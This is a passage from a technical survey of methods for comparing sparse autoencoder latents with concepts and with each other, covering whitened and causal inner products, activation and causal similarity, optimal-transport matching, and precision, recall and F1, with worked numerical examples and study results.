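vᵀΣ⁻¹d / ( √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) )

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) points out that the many ways to whiten the same data differ only by a rotation, which leaves inner products and cosines unchanged. Atoms and differences of means don't need centring, because they represent changes to an activation vector, not positions in the space.

Whitening can change which atom best matches a concept. Suppose the first of two neurons has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. The concept vector is (10, 1), and the atoms are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The ordinary cosines are 0.995 and 0.774, so the first atom is the better match. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The concept becomes (1, 1), and the atoms become (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 1). Their cosines with the concept are now 0.707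 and 0.774, so the second atom is the better match.

The concept shifts each neuron by one standard deviation, but the first atom does not affect the second neuron. This difference was nearly invisible in the original coordinates because the second neuron's values are so small.

This example also shows that whitening changes relative lengths. Atoms that all had length 1 before whitening usually have different lengths afterwards, so Mahalanobis distance and whitened cosine can rank atoms differently even when ordinary distance and cosine rank them the same. The identity from earlier in this section applies again only after rescaling the whitened atoms to equal length.

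#### Whitening and classifiers

Whitening is closely related to the best classifier from the previous section, whose weights were w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. The whitened inner product between the difference of means and an atom is therefore

Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ d = w · d

This is the amount by which adding the atom to an activation vector raises the classifier's score. In the example, w is (0.1, 1), and adding the atoms raises the score by 0.1 and 1.1. (The classifier uses the covariance within each class, while whitening often uses the covariance of all the data, but for two classes this only multiplies w by a constant.)

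A classifier's weights already include Σ⁻¹, so there is no need to whiten them with it again. Doing so in the example would give (0.001, 1), which almost ignores the first neuron. The whitened inner product for comparing two classifiers, or a classifier and an encoder vector, uses Σ rather than Σ⁻¹. wᵀΣw′ is the covariance between the two scores across the data, and the cosine it defines is their correlation.

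#### Does the space have natural coordinates?

A more fundamental argument for whitening is that the network's behaviour may not depend on the coordinates used to compute ordinary cosines. If a layer's output h goes into a linear map W, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the network's predictions unchanged for any invertible matrix D, but it can change the angles between vectors a lot. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this replacement in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists averaged 0.72, which means roughly one or two of the ten changed.

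Whitened cosines don't have this problem, because D changes both the vectors and Σ, and the two effects cancel. More generally, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the claim that concepts correspond to directions is a family of claims, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

The argument has limits for sparse autoencoders, though, because their training minimises Euclidean reconstruction error, which makes the atoms depend on the original coordinates. Retraining the autoencoder after applying D would probably produce different atoms. Whitening after training makes the comparison independent of coordinates, but the latents being compared still depend on the coordinates used in training.

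#### When whitening goes wrong

Whitening magnifies directions with little variance, and these may contain mostly noise. Suppose the example had a third neuron with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the concept vector's component for that neuron had an error of 0.05 from a small sample. After whitening, the error would be 5, five times as large as either of the real components. The covariance matrix Σ is also hard to estimate when there are few activation vectors per dimension, and it has no inverse if there are fewer vectors than dimensions.

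Even with a good estimate, whitening may emphasise the wrong directions. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) found that the length of a whitened embedding mostly measures how much of it lies outside the directions that carry meaning. This is useful for detecting unusual inputs, but not obviously for matching concepts. A common remedy, described in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025), is to keep only the directions with the most variance and whiten those. This should make the scores more stable, but it may discard a concept that the network represents weakly.

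### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives a metric from the model's vocabulary instead of the variance of activation vectors. A language model has an *unembedding vector* γ for each token, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of its γ with the final activation vector. Training depends only on these scores, so the same freedom to change coordinates applies, and choosing a metric requires some further principle.

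Their principle is that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. For example, changing "king" to "queen" changes the gender, and changing it to "roi" changes the language. Either change is possible without the other, so the two concepts should have an inner product of zero. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to the *causal inner product*, which for two vectors in the unembedding space is

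γᵀ C⁻¹ γ′

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The assumptions actually allow a whole family of inner products, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest, without a principle for preferring it.

They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Most pairs of concept vectors were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as those about verbs, had larger inner products. The metric also produced usable steering vectors. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the relative probability of "king" and "King".

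Atoms are in the activation space, not the unembedding space, so the formula for comparing them with concept vectors is different. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) shows, lengths in the activation space use C itself, not its inverse. The inner product between a concept vector and an atom is then

vᵀ C d

Adding d to the final activation vector changes each token's score by γ · d, so vᵀCd is the covariance, over the vocabulary, between the score changes that v and d produce. The corresponding cosine is the correlation between those changes, and it is close to the output-based measures in the next section. Using C⁻¹ here by mistake would give the most weight to directions that barely affect the scores.

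#### Objections to the causal inner product

The metric applies to the final layer. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers, where researchers train most sparse autoencoders, to future work. Later layers transform intermediate activations before they reach the unembedding, so C may not describe their geometry.

The evidence for the final layer is also weaker than it first appeared. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated a later experiment that used the same metric, but with deliberately bad concepts. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, though opposites should presumably have a negative inner product. Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", produced the same geometry as real ones, and so did an untrained unembedding matrix. Whitening makes vocabulary vectors closer to perpendicular, and random vectors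 in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) says these results weaken the original claims, but other work, including *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), still uses the metric.

This criticism mainly concerns whether perpendicular concepts are evidence of anything. Matching instead requires the correct atom to have the highest score, which a metric could achieve even if unrelated concepts were perpendicular by default. The result for joy and sadness is more worrying because it suggests that the metric may fail to distinguish an opposite concept from an irrelevant one.

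### What a low cosine means

Walker raised the same doubt about ordinary cosines after comparing concept vectors with latents in a vision transformer trained to classify images into ten categories, such as horses and automobiles. The cosines increased through the layers but were "relatively small" in every experiment. Walker took the small values as a possible sign that the Euclidean inner product is not the best measure of similarity and pointed to the causal inner product as an alternative.

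However, the low cosines could arise without any problem with the metric. Each of Walker's concept vectors points from one category to another, for example from automobiles to horses. Suppose the autoencoder has one perfect latent for each category, with perpendicular atoms of length 1, and the concept vector is the horse atom minus the automobile atom. Its cosine with the horse atom is then only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If splitting spreads each category over four perpendicular latents that contribute equally, the cosine with each horse latent falls to 1/√8 ≈ 0.35.

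The latents with the highest cosines also seem to have been reasonable matches. The images that activated them most showed features of the target category, unlike the images that most activated randomly chosen latents. A metric can therefore give low scores and still rank the latents usefully. If the best score is 0.3, it would be premature to change the metric before checking how the concept vector was constructed, whether the concept is split across several latents, and what scores would occur by chance.

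### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't have a single direction, so no metric that compares two vectors will work well for them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for days, colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation vector gradually from one day's average to the next, the model's output also changed gradually, so the arrangement affects behaviour.

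Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle. Monday is at 0 degrees, so Wednesday is at 103 degrees, and the cosine between them is −0.22. Anyone who used Monday's direction to represent "day of the week" would conclude that a latent for Wednesday was unrelated to the concept. Averaging the days doesn't help, because the average is the centre of the circle, which contains no information about which day it is.

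A better method is to measure how far an atom is from the *subspace* that contains the circle. To find the subspace, average the activation vectors for each day, subtract the overall average, and use principal component analysis to find the two perpendicular directions with the most variation, u₁ and u₂. The projection of an atom onto the subspace is

Pd = (u₁ · d) u₁ + (u₂ · d) u₂

and its distance from the subspace is ‖d − Pd‖. For an atom of length 1, this equals √(1 − ‖Pd‖²), and ‖Pd‖ is the cosine of the angle between the atom and the subspace. It would be 1 for a Wednesday latent whose atom lies in the plane of the circle. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses the same kind of projection to separate the part of a representation that contains a concept, such as grammatical gender, from the rest.

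For a one-dimensional subspace, ‖Pd‖ is the absolute value of the cosine, so the measure ignores sign. An atom for "cold" would be as close to a temperature subspace as an atom for "hot". This works for finding every latent related to temperature, but not for deciding which temperature each one represents. Adding dimensions brings every atom closer to the subspace, so scores for subspaces of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

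A small distance doesn't mean that a single latent has captured the concept. Bhalla and colleagues describe two good ways for an autoencoder to represent a curve. A small group of latents can span the whole subspace and all be active on every input from the curve, or each latent can cover one part of the curve, as a Wednesday latent would for the days of the week. They usually found an inefficient mixture of the two. Distance to a subspace can therefore help find candidate latents, but deciding how many of them belong to the concept is a separate problem.

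### Choosing a metric

No published study appears to have matched the same latents to the same labelled concepts by Euclidean distance, cosine and whitened cosine, then tested which matches were best. The nearest evidence, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), covers only cosine. It compared each match's cosine with how specific the effect of removing the latent was. The correlation was 0.657 across two autoencoders, so cosine accounted for less than half of the variation. One explanation is that a latent's decoder vector can have the right direction while the latent rarely activates, because TopK keeps only the highest activations and other latents often have higher ones.

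*Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired latents from different training runs on CLIP in two ways, by the cosine between their atoms and by their activations on 50,000 images. The average cosine between paired atoms in TopK autoencoders was 0.558 with the first method and 0.525 with the second, and both methods ranked the types of autoencoder in the same order. This is good evidence that average cosine works for comparing autoencoders, but weaker evidence that cosine is reliable for any particular pair of latents.

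The metrics in this section, like any distance between atoms, also can't distinguish latents that differ only in their constants. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of examples and point out that a direction alone doesn't determine such a set. Two latents can have identical atoms and encoder vectors but different constants, so that one is active on every dog and the other only on the clearest photographs of dogs.

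Given this evidence, ordinary cosine is the best default for comparing atoms with a difference of means. It takes little compute, and an atom's arbitrary length doesn't affect it. Euclidean distance is worth using only when the lengths are meaningful, for example after multiplying each atom by its typical activation.

Whitened cosine is also worth computing if a few directions account for most of the variance and there are many more activation vectors than dimensions. If it selects the same latent as ordinary cosine, the choice of metric doesn't matter for that concept. If it selects a different one, the match should be the latent whose activations better separate labelled examples that were not used to build the concept vector. The causal inner product is reasonable only at the final layer. For a concept with several ordered or cyclic values, distance to a subspace should replace all of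 these metrics.

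## Comparing when latents fire and what they change

Comparing latents by their activations or their effects on the output requires running data through the network. This takes more work than comparing atoms and can lead to a different match.

### Three measures of shared activity

*Activation similarity* multiplies two latents' activations on each input, averages the products, and divides by the latents' overall size:

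ρ(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √( E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²] )

E is the average over inputs. The result is 1 if the two activations are proportional on every input, and 0 if the latents are never active together. *Pearson correlation* is the same formula after subtracting each latent's mean activation. *Jaccard overlap* is the number of inputs on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which at least one is, so it ignores activation strength. All three can also compare a latent with a concept, using the concept's label of 1 or 0 in place of the second activation.

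Suppose latent A is active on four of eight photographs, and B, C and D are candidates for matching it.

| Latent | Activations on the eight photographs | Activation similarity to A | Pearson correlation with A | Jaccard overlap with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | | | |
| B | 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| C | 1, 1, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
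| D | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

For A and B, the products sum to 32 and the squares to 40 and 32, so the activation similarity is 32/√(40 × 32) = 0.89. Each measure ranks a different latent highest. B has the highest activation similarity because it matches A where A is strongest. C has perfect Jaccard overlap because it is active on exactly the same photographs as A, even though its strengths are reversed. D has the highest Pearson correlation because it rises by 1 on A's four photographs, and the correlation is unaffected by D's constant background of 2.

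Centring matters mainly for latents like D. If we add 92 photographs on which A and B are inactive and D stays at 2, the activation similarity and Pearson correlation between A and B differ by less than 0.002. But D's activation similarity to A falls to 0.28, while its Pearson correlation with A rises to 0.95.

Jaccard overlap depends on the threshold above which a latent counts as active. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, use 20% of each latent's maximum activation, because maximums vary widely between latents. The overlaps in the table stay the same at this threshold, but at 60%, C's overlap with A drops from 1 to 0 and B's rises to 1. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead choose the best threshold for each latent when they define what it means for a latent to recover a feature. With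 a threshold of 2.5, D would be active on exactly the photographs on which A is active.

The comparison should also include inputs on which one latent is inactive. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares activations across language models, keeps them because activity in one model but not the other is a real disagreement. Dropping every photograph where A or C is zero would change their correlation from 0.41 to −1, because in the remaining photographs A fires more strongly where C fires more weakly.

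All three measures are symmetric, so they can't distinguish a latent that is too narrow from one that is too broad. Balcells and colleagues add two measures that can. *Sufficiency* is how often the second latent is active when the first is, and *necessity* is how often the first is active when the second is. B is 100% sufficient and 50% necessary for A, while D is 50% sufficient and 100% necessary. If a concept label replaces the second latent, sufficiency is precision and necessity is recall.

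### Pairing latents by their activations

Balcells and colleagues used these measures to connect latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents per layer. They set a cutoff for "the same meaning" by having a person judge the descriptions of random pairs and moving the cutoff up or down after each judgement. It settled at a Pearson correlation of about 0.95. More than half of the latents at each layer had no match above this cutoff in the neighbouring layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

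Some matches helped with naming. One latent had the description "words related to padding or cushioning", but it had a correlation of 0.99 with a next-layer latent for flat objects such as writing pads. Its strongest tokens were just "pad" and "pads". When two highly correlated latents have different descriptions, both descriptions are therefore worth checking.

The same approach works between models, provided they split text into the same tokens. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each latent in one with the most correlated latent in the other. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no shared word among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This usually left about 20%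 of the pairs.

They then tested whether the paired atoms had a similar arrangement in both models, using a score based on the correlations between the two spaces after the best linear alignment. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. This is good evidence of shared structure among the pairs that survived the filters, but it provides little information about the other 80%. High activation correlations didn't guarantee similar geometry. Some sets of pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 but a geometric score of only about 0.03.

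#### How much data a correlation needs

Laptev and colleagues preferred atoms partly because activation correlations require a lot of data. Most latents are rarely active, so even a large sample may contain few inputs that matter for a given pair. A latent active on one token in 100,000 would be active only about 100 times in ten million tokens. In the worst case, two latents are each active only once in the sample, on the same token, and their correlation is exactly 1.

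Studies differ in how much text they use. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 to 30,000 tokens for their main comparisons, but report that changing the amount didn't drastically alter their results. *Towards Universality* (2024) used a million tokens to pair latents between Pythia, a family of small open language models, and Mamba, a model with a different architecture. Balcells and colleagues used ten million tokens and treated pairs with ten or fewer shared activations as never active together.

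Recomputing the correlations on 100 million tokens changed them by an average of only 0.00019. This average could hide large changes in the few pairs that count as matches, because it covers hundreds of millions of pairs per layer, most of which have correlations near zero.

More data may not solve the problem for rare latents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), latents that were active less often had less similar counterparts when the same autoencoder was retrained. A low score for a rare latent may therefore mean that the other autoencoder has no equivalent.

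The scores are straightforward to compute from running totals of the activations, their squares and their products, without storing the activations themselves. Matching 50 concepts to 16,000 latents takes 800,000 products per input, far fewer than the 600 million pairs between two layers in the GPT-2 study.

#### How the score changes with the data

Suppose a "face" latent has an activation of 1 on every portrait, and a "smile" latent has an activation of 1 only on the smiling ones. If a fraction p of the portraits are smiling, the activation similarity is √p. The same two latents therefore have a similarity of 0.9 on a dataset where 81% of people smile, and 0.5 where 25% do, so a score needs to come with a description of its data.

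Suvorikova and colleagues measured this effect in five autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points. They compared the autoencoders on stories about animals and stories about families, dividing each latent's activity among its counterparts by solving a transport problem (covered in the next section). The average mismatch was 2.6% higher on the family stories. Differences were more common for individual groups of latents, where the division changed between topics in 91 of 120 tests. However, the model was tiny, and the average difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero in three larger models with ten autoencoders each.

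### Comparing effects on the output

Causal similarity replaces activations with effects. Let F be the part of the network after the autoencoder's layer, so that F(a) is an output such as the scores of all possible next tokens. Removing latent j from input x changes the output by

eⱼ(x) = F( a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ ) − F( a(x) )

*Causal similarity* is the normalised average product of these changes:

s(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √( E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖² )

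Causal similarity ranges from 1, when the two removals always have proportional effects, to −1, when the effects are always opposite. Computing it takes a separate pass through the later layers for each active latent on each token. With 300 active latents, that is 300 extra passes for a single token, so it makes sense to compute it only for candidates that another measure has shortlisted.

The *first-order* version avoids these passes by treating the later layers as approximately linear near a(x). It uses the *Jacobian* J(x), a matrix containing how much each output changes per unit change in each coordinate of the activation vector. The estimated effect is

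qⱼ(x) = −hⱼ(x) J(x) dⱼ

and the similarity formula is otherwise the same. If the output is a single number, one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every latent at once.

The approximation is worst for strong activations. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the error in each effect is at most half the activation squared times the maximum curvature of F between the original activation vector and the vector with the latent removed. Doubling the activation can therefore quadruple the error. Curvature at the original vector alone does not reliably indicate the size of the error. For example, if F(z) = z + 9z³ and z = 0, removing a latent that contributes 1 changes F by −10, but the estimated change is −1 because the slope at zero is 1. The curvature at zero is also zero, so it gives no sign of this error. Spot checks against exact removals should therefore include the inputs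 on which the latent is most active.

### How the three similarities are related

Decoder similarity is the cosine between two atoms. Suvorikova and colleagues show that activation and causal similarity are also cosines, but in larger spaces. Each row of activations in the table above is a vector with one coordinate per photograph, and activation similarity is the cosine between two rows. For causal similarity, the vector contains the change in every output on every input.

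Similarity can fall along a chain of matches. If latents A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the angle between A and C can be twice the angle between each matched pair. The similarity between A and C could then be as low as 0.62.

The three values can still differ greatly for the same pair of latents. Suppose a network represents brightness along one direction, and an autoencoder has one latent for brightness up to 2 and another for brightness above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1 because they have the same atom, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active together.

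Conversely, two latents can fire together but have different decoder directions. Suppose every review in a dataset that mentions a price also mentions a currency, and the network represents the two equally strongly in perpendicular directions. The latents for price and currency would have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. We couldn't tell which latent means "price" from any number of these reviews, but we could from a few that mention a price without a currency. In both examples, the autoencoder reconstructs the activation vectors exactly.

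#### Causal similarity as a product

If the Jacobian is the same for every input, first-order causal similarity splits into two factors:

s(j, k) = ρ(j, k) × cos( Jdⱼ, Jdₖ )

The first factor is activation similarity. The second is the cosine between the atoms' effects on the output.

Latents A and B from the table have an activation similarity of 0.89. If their atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their decoder similarity is 0.6. If the later layers keep the first coordinate and multiply the second by 0.1, the effects are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.08), which have a cosine of 0.99, and causal similarity is 0.89. If the later layers instead multiply the first coordinate by 0.1 and keep the second, the effects are (0.1, 0) and (0.06, 0.8), and causal similarity falls to about 0.07, even though the latents are the same.

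Nearly parallel atoms can have opposite effects. The atoms (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the first coordinate doesn't affect the later layers, one latent raises the output and the other lowers it, so their causal similarity is the negative of their activation similarity. Whitening might reveal the small difference between these atoms, but it weights directions by their variance rather than their effect on the output.

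The output must also contain more than one number for the second factor to be informative. With a single number, the cosine of two nonzero effects is always 1 or −1, so causal similarity is just activation similarity with a sign. At the final layer, J is the unembedding matrix (ignoring any normalisation step), so the second factor is almost the same as the cosine based on C from the previous section, except that C is centred.

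In real networks J varies with the input, so the product is only approximate. With a constant J, first-order causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, so it can be low even for latents that have the same effect. Suppose splitting has produced one latent for smiling men and another for smiling women, with identical atoms. Their effects on the output may be identical whenever they are active, but they are never active together, so their causal similarity is 0. Comparing Jdⱼ with Jdₖ directly is a better way to tell whether two latents do the same thing.

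#### What splitting and absorption do to the scores

Splitting a latent into several lowers activation similarity even when the several together capture all of its activity. If one autoencoder has a single latent and another divides the same activity equally among four, each of the four has an activation similarity of √(1/4) = 0.5 with the single latent.

Absorption may barely lower the activation similarity between two latents. Suppose Border Collies account for a tenth of a "dog" latent's mean squared activation, and in a second autoencoder a Border Collie latent fires on those cases instead of the "dog" latent. The two "dog" latents have an activation similarity of √0.9 ≈ 0.95, which looks like an excellent match. The original "dog" latent's similarity to the Border Collie latent is only √0.1 ≈ 0.32. The best candidate can therefore score high and still miss an entire breed, so inputs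 that activate only one of the two "dog" latents are worth examining.

### Where decoder similarity misses causal links

The constructed cases show that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur. The closest thing to a large test is *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026). It examines how latents in one layer of Pythia-160M affect latents in the next, and whether the cosines between atoms would have revealed those effects.

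A language model keeps a running vector of activations for each token, and every layer adds to it, partly through a small network called an MLP. Droste and colleagues trained autoencoders on the running vector after layer 7, on the MLP's output in layer 8, and on the running vector after layer 8. They looked for triples in which a "state" latent from after layer 7 and an "update" latent from the layer 8 MLP together predict a "target" latent after layer 8.

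The score for a triple of latents compares the target's average activation when both of the others are active with the average you would predict from each one separately. If the target averages 0.1 overall, 1 when the first of the others is active, 1 when the second is active, and 5 when both are, the excess is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0.1 = 3.1. Dividing the excess by the target's standard deviation gives the score and keeps latents with large activations from dominating.

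This process and some filtering left 262,735 triples from 20 million tokens. For each one, the researchers removed the update latent's contribution on tokens where the state latent was also active, and measured the change in the target. The target changed by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 triples (14.5%). Among these strong triples, 88.0% had state-target and update-target cosines both below 0.7, and 62.1% had both below 0.4.

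When the cosine between update and target was at least 0.7, 70.2% of triples had a strong effect, nearly five times the overall rate. A high cosine is therefore good evidence that two latents are linked, though a low one does little to rule out a link.

The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. Of the 12,139 strong triples, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9% had both below 0.4. Choosing the 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target would have recovered 68.2% of the strong ones, compared with 13.8% using the cosine between state and target.

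"Strong" may also overstate the effect. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, it is small for a latent that rarely fires. A latent with an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a change of 6% of its usual activation would count as strong.

More importantly, one latent can affect another without sharing its meaning. For example, a latent for "thunder" could help activate a latent for "storm". The study is strong evidence against using decoder similarity to find causal links, but it doesn't show that decoder similarity gives latents the wrong names. Leask's comparison within GPT-2, where decoder and activation similarity agreed closely for pairs above 0.5, is more relevant to naming. Balcells and colleagues checked the connection between activity and effects by removing latents. Pairs with higher activation scores had larger effects on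 average, but the link was weak, especially for Jaccard overlap. Their test could also miss effects when a second latent did the same job as the one they removed.

### Comparing the states on which latents are active

Activation similarity is high only when two latents are active on the same tokens. Two latents for cars score 0 if one is active only on "car" and the other only on "automobile". *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead compares the network's activation vectors on the tokens where each latent is most active.

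They give each of these vectors a weight proportional to the latent's activation, with the weights summing to 1. To compare two latents, they move one set of weights onto the other, multiply each amount moved by how far it moves, and add up the results. The distance between the latents is the smallest total possible. For example, suppose the vectors are single numbers. One latent has weights of 0.75 at position 1 and 0.25 at position 3, and another has 0.5 at each. Moving 0.25 from position 1 to position 3 gives a distance of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by ten doesn't change its weights, so the distance stays the same. For latents from different layers, they take all the vectors from one layer, using the same tokens.

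A language model judged whether the matched latents had similar descriptions. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, it accepted 58.6% of these matches, compared with 20.4% for decoder cosine and 17.2% for squared distance between atoms. Between layers 12 and 25, the figures were 33.6%, 10.0% and 6.6%. In GPT-2, the advantage over decoder cosine between neighbouring layers was much smaller, at 68.2% against 66.2%.

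The judge probably favoured the method somewhat, because it relied on descriptions of the tokens that activate each latent, and the method uses the same kind of tokens. When the researchers replaced latents with their matches and reconstructed the activation vectors, the methods differed very little. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the reconstructions explained 71.96% of the variance with transport and 71.81% with decoder cosine. None of the rival methods in the matching test used activation correlation, so the gain may come from using activations rather than from transport in particular.

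A test on arithmetic had a clearer correct answer. Cao and colleagues gave Gemma all 100 sums of two digits and recorded each latent's activation on the equals sign. Each latent's activations form a ten-by-ten grid, and a latent for "the first number is 5" is active along one row. Volunteers compared the grids without knowing which method had produced each match, and ranked the transport matches well above the others. Activation similarity might also do well here. The only sum that activates both the latent for "the first number is 5" and the one for "the second number is 5" is 5 + 5, so with equal activations their similarity is 0.1.

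Cao and colleagues also derive a rule for when to trust a match. If every estimated distance is within some margin of its true value, the closest candidate is certain to be the right one when its lead over the runner-up is more than twice that margin. The same reasoning applies to any similarity score. A latent that leads by 0.01 on a small sample could easily lose that lead on a larger one.

### Measures for naming, monitoring and steering

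The best starting point for naming a latent is the similarity between its activations and a concept's labels, measured by Pearson correlation if the latent is active on most inputs. If labels are scarce, decoder similarity can produce a shortlist to check on the available labelled examples. Causal similarity is less suitable because a label has no effect on the model's output that could be compared with the latent's effect.

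Monitoring depends on whether the latent activates above a fixed threshold on the data being monitored. Sufficiency and necessity are more useful here than a single similarity score. For example, B and D both have a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 with A, but B would miss half the cases and raise no false alarms, while D would flag every photograph until someone raised its threshold.

Steering depends on a latent's effect on the output, so it needs a causal measure. Removing a latent shows its effect only on inputs where it is already active, but steering often adds its atom to inputs where it is inactive. A better test is to add the atom to the intended prompts and compare the resulting change in output with the change the concept should produce. For formality, the latter could be the difference in output between prompts that ask for a formal reply and otherwise identical prompts that don't.

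## Assigning one latent or several to each concept

The measures covered so far score each latent against each concept, but assigning latents to concepts from those scores requires a further rule. The choice of rule matters most when a concept is split across several latents, because then no single latent fits it well.

### Precision, recall and F1

We can compute precision and recall from inputs labelled for the concept, counting the latent as active or inactive on each one. Precision is the share of the latent's active inputs that have the concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the latent. Inputs that activate the latent but lack the concept are *false positives*.

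The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. If 1% of images show a dog, a latent that is active on every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01 for "dog". Their ordinary average is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

The *F-beta score* changes the balance:

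Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score gives more weight to precision when β is below 1 and to recall when β is above 1. A latent with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.667, an F0.5 of 0.833 and an F2 of 0.556.

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the latent and the label agree, is a poor metric for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a latent that is never active has 99% accuracy but an F1 score of zero.

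*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics by checking whether scores fell when the labels became clearly wrong. One test makes the concept too narrow by removing half its labels at random, and the other makes it too broad by adding labels. For a latent that perfectly matches a concept found in 1% of images, removing half the labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%, but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.667.

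Only five metrics passed both tests: F1, Jaccard overlap, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The difference in mean activation, which Lee and colleagues used to choose latents for object categories, failed. Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't make a metric good for every purpose. F1 and Jaccard overlap always rank latents in the same order for a given concept, because Jaccard overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1), so computing one of them is enough.

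Papers differ on which number they call precision and which they call recall. Oikarinen and colleagues ask how well a concept predicts a latent's activity, so they treat the activity as the ground truth, which swaps the two names. In their example, a latent is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. As a detector of "animal", it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 by the definitions above, but a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 by theirs. F1 is the same either way, but F0.5 under one definition equals F2 under the other.

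### The activation threshold

All of these counts depend on the threshold above which a latent is considered active. The simplest threshold is zero, which suits TopK autoencoders because they already remove most weak activations. Zero is less suitable for latents with many weak activations, because every one of those activations would be counted.

Another option is to count a latent as active on a fixed share of inputs, those where its activation is highest. This makes latents with different activation scales comparable, but it limits recall. If the top 1% of images count as active and the concept occurs in 5% of them, recall can't exceed 0.2 and F1 can't exceed 0.333.

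Using a separate threshold for each latent avoids both problems but gives more chances to find a match by luck. Trying ten thresholds on 16,000 latents gives 160,000 candidates per concept, so it is safer to choose the latent and its threshold on one part of the labelled data and report F1 on the rest.

### One latent for each concept

The most common rule assigns each concept the latent with the highest score. Several concepts can share a latent, and most latents remain unmatched. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses the same rule to compare two networks. It pairs each unit with the most correlated unit in the other network on training data, then measures the pairs' correlations on test data.

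Sharing can be informative. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, point out that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may all involve one latent for yellow. (They call the best-latent rule "one-to-one", although it allows sharing.)

A stricter rule keeps only *mutual best* pairs, in which the latent and the concept are each other's best match. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this rule to find neurons that correspond across models, because it removes one-sided matches. A looser version requires each to be among the other's top k matches.

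A true one-to-one assignment gives every concept a different latent and makes the total score as high as possible. As *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes for neurons, this takes two steps, building a matrix of costs and then finding the cheapest assignment. The three rules can all disagree, as with these invented F1 scores:

| Concept | Latent P | Latent Q | Latent R |
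|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow head | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
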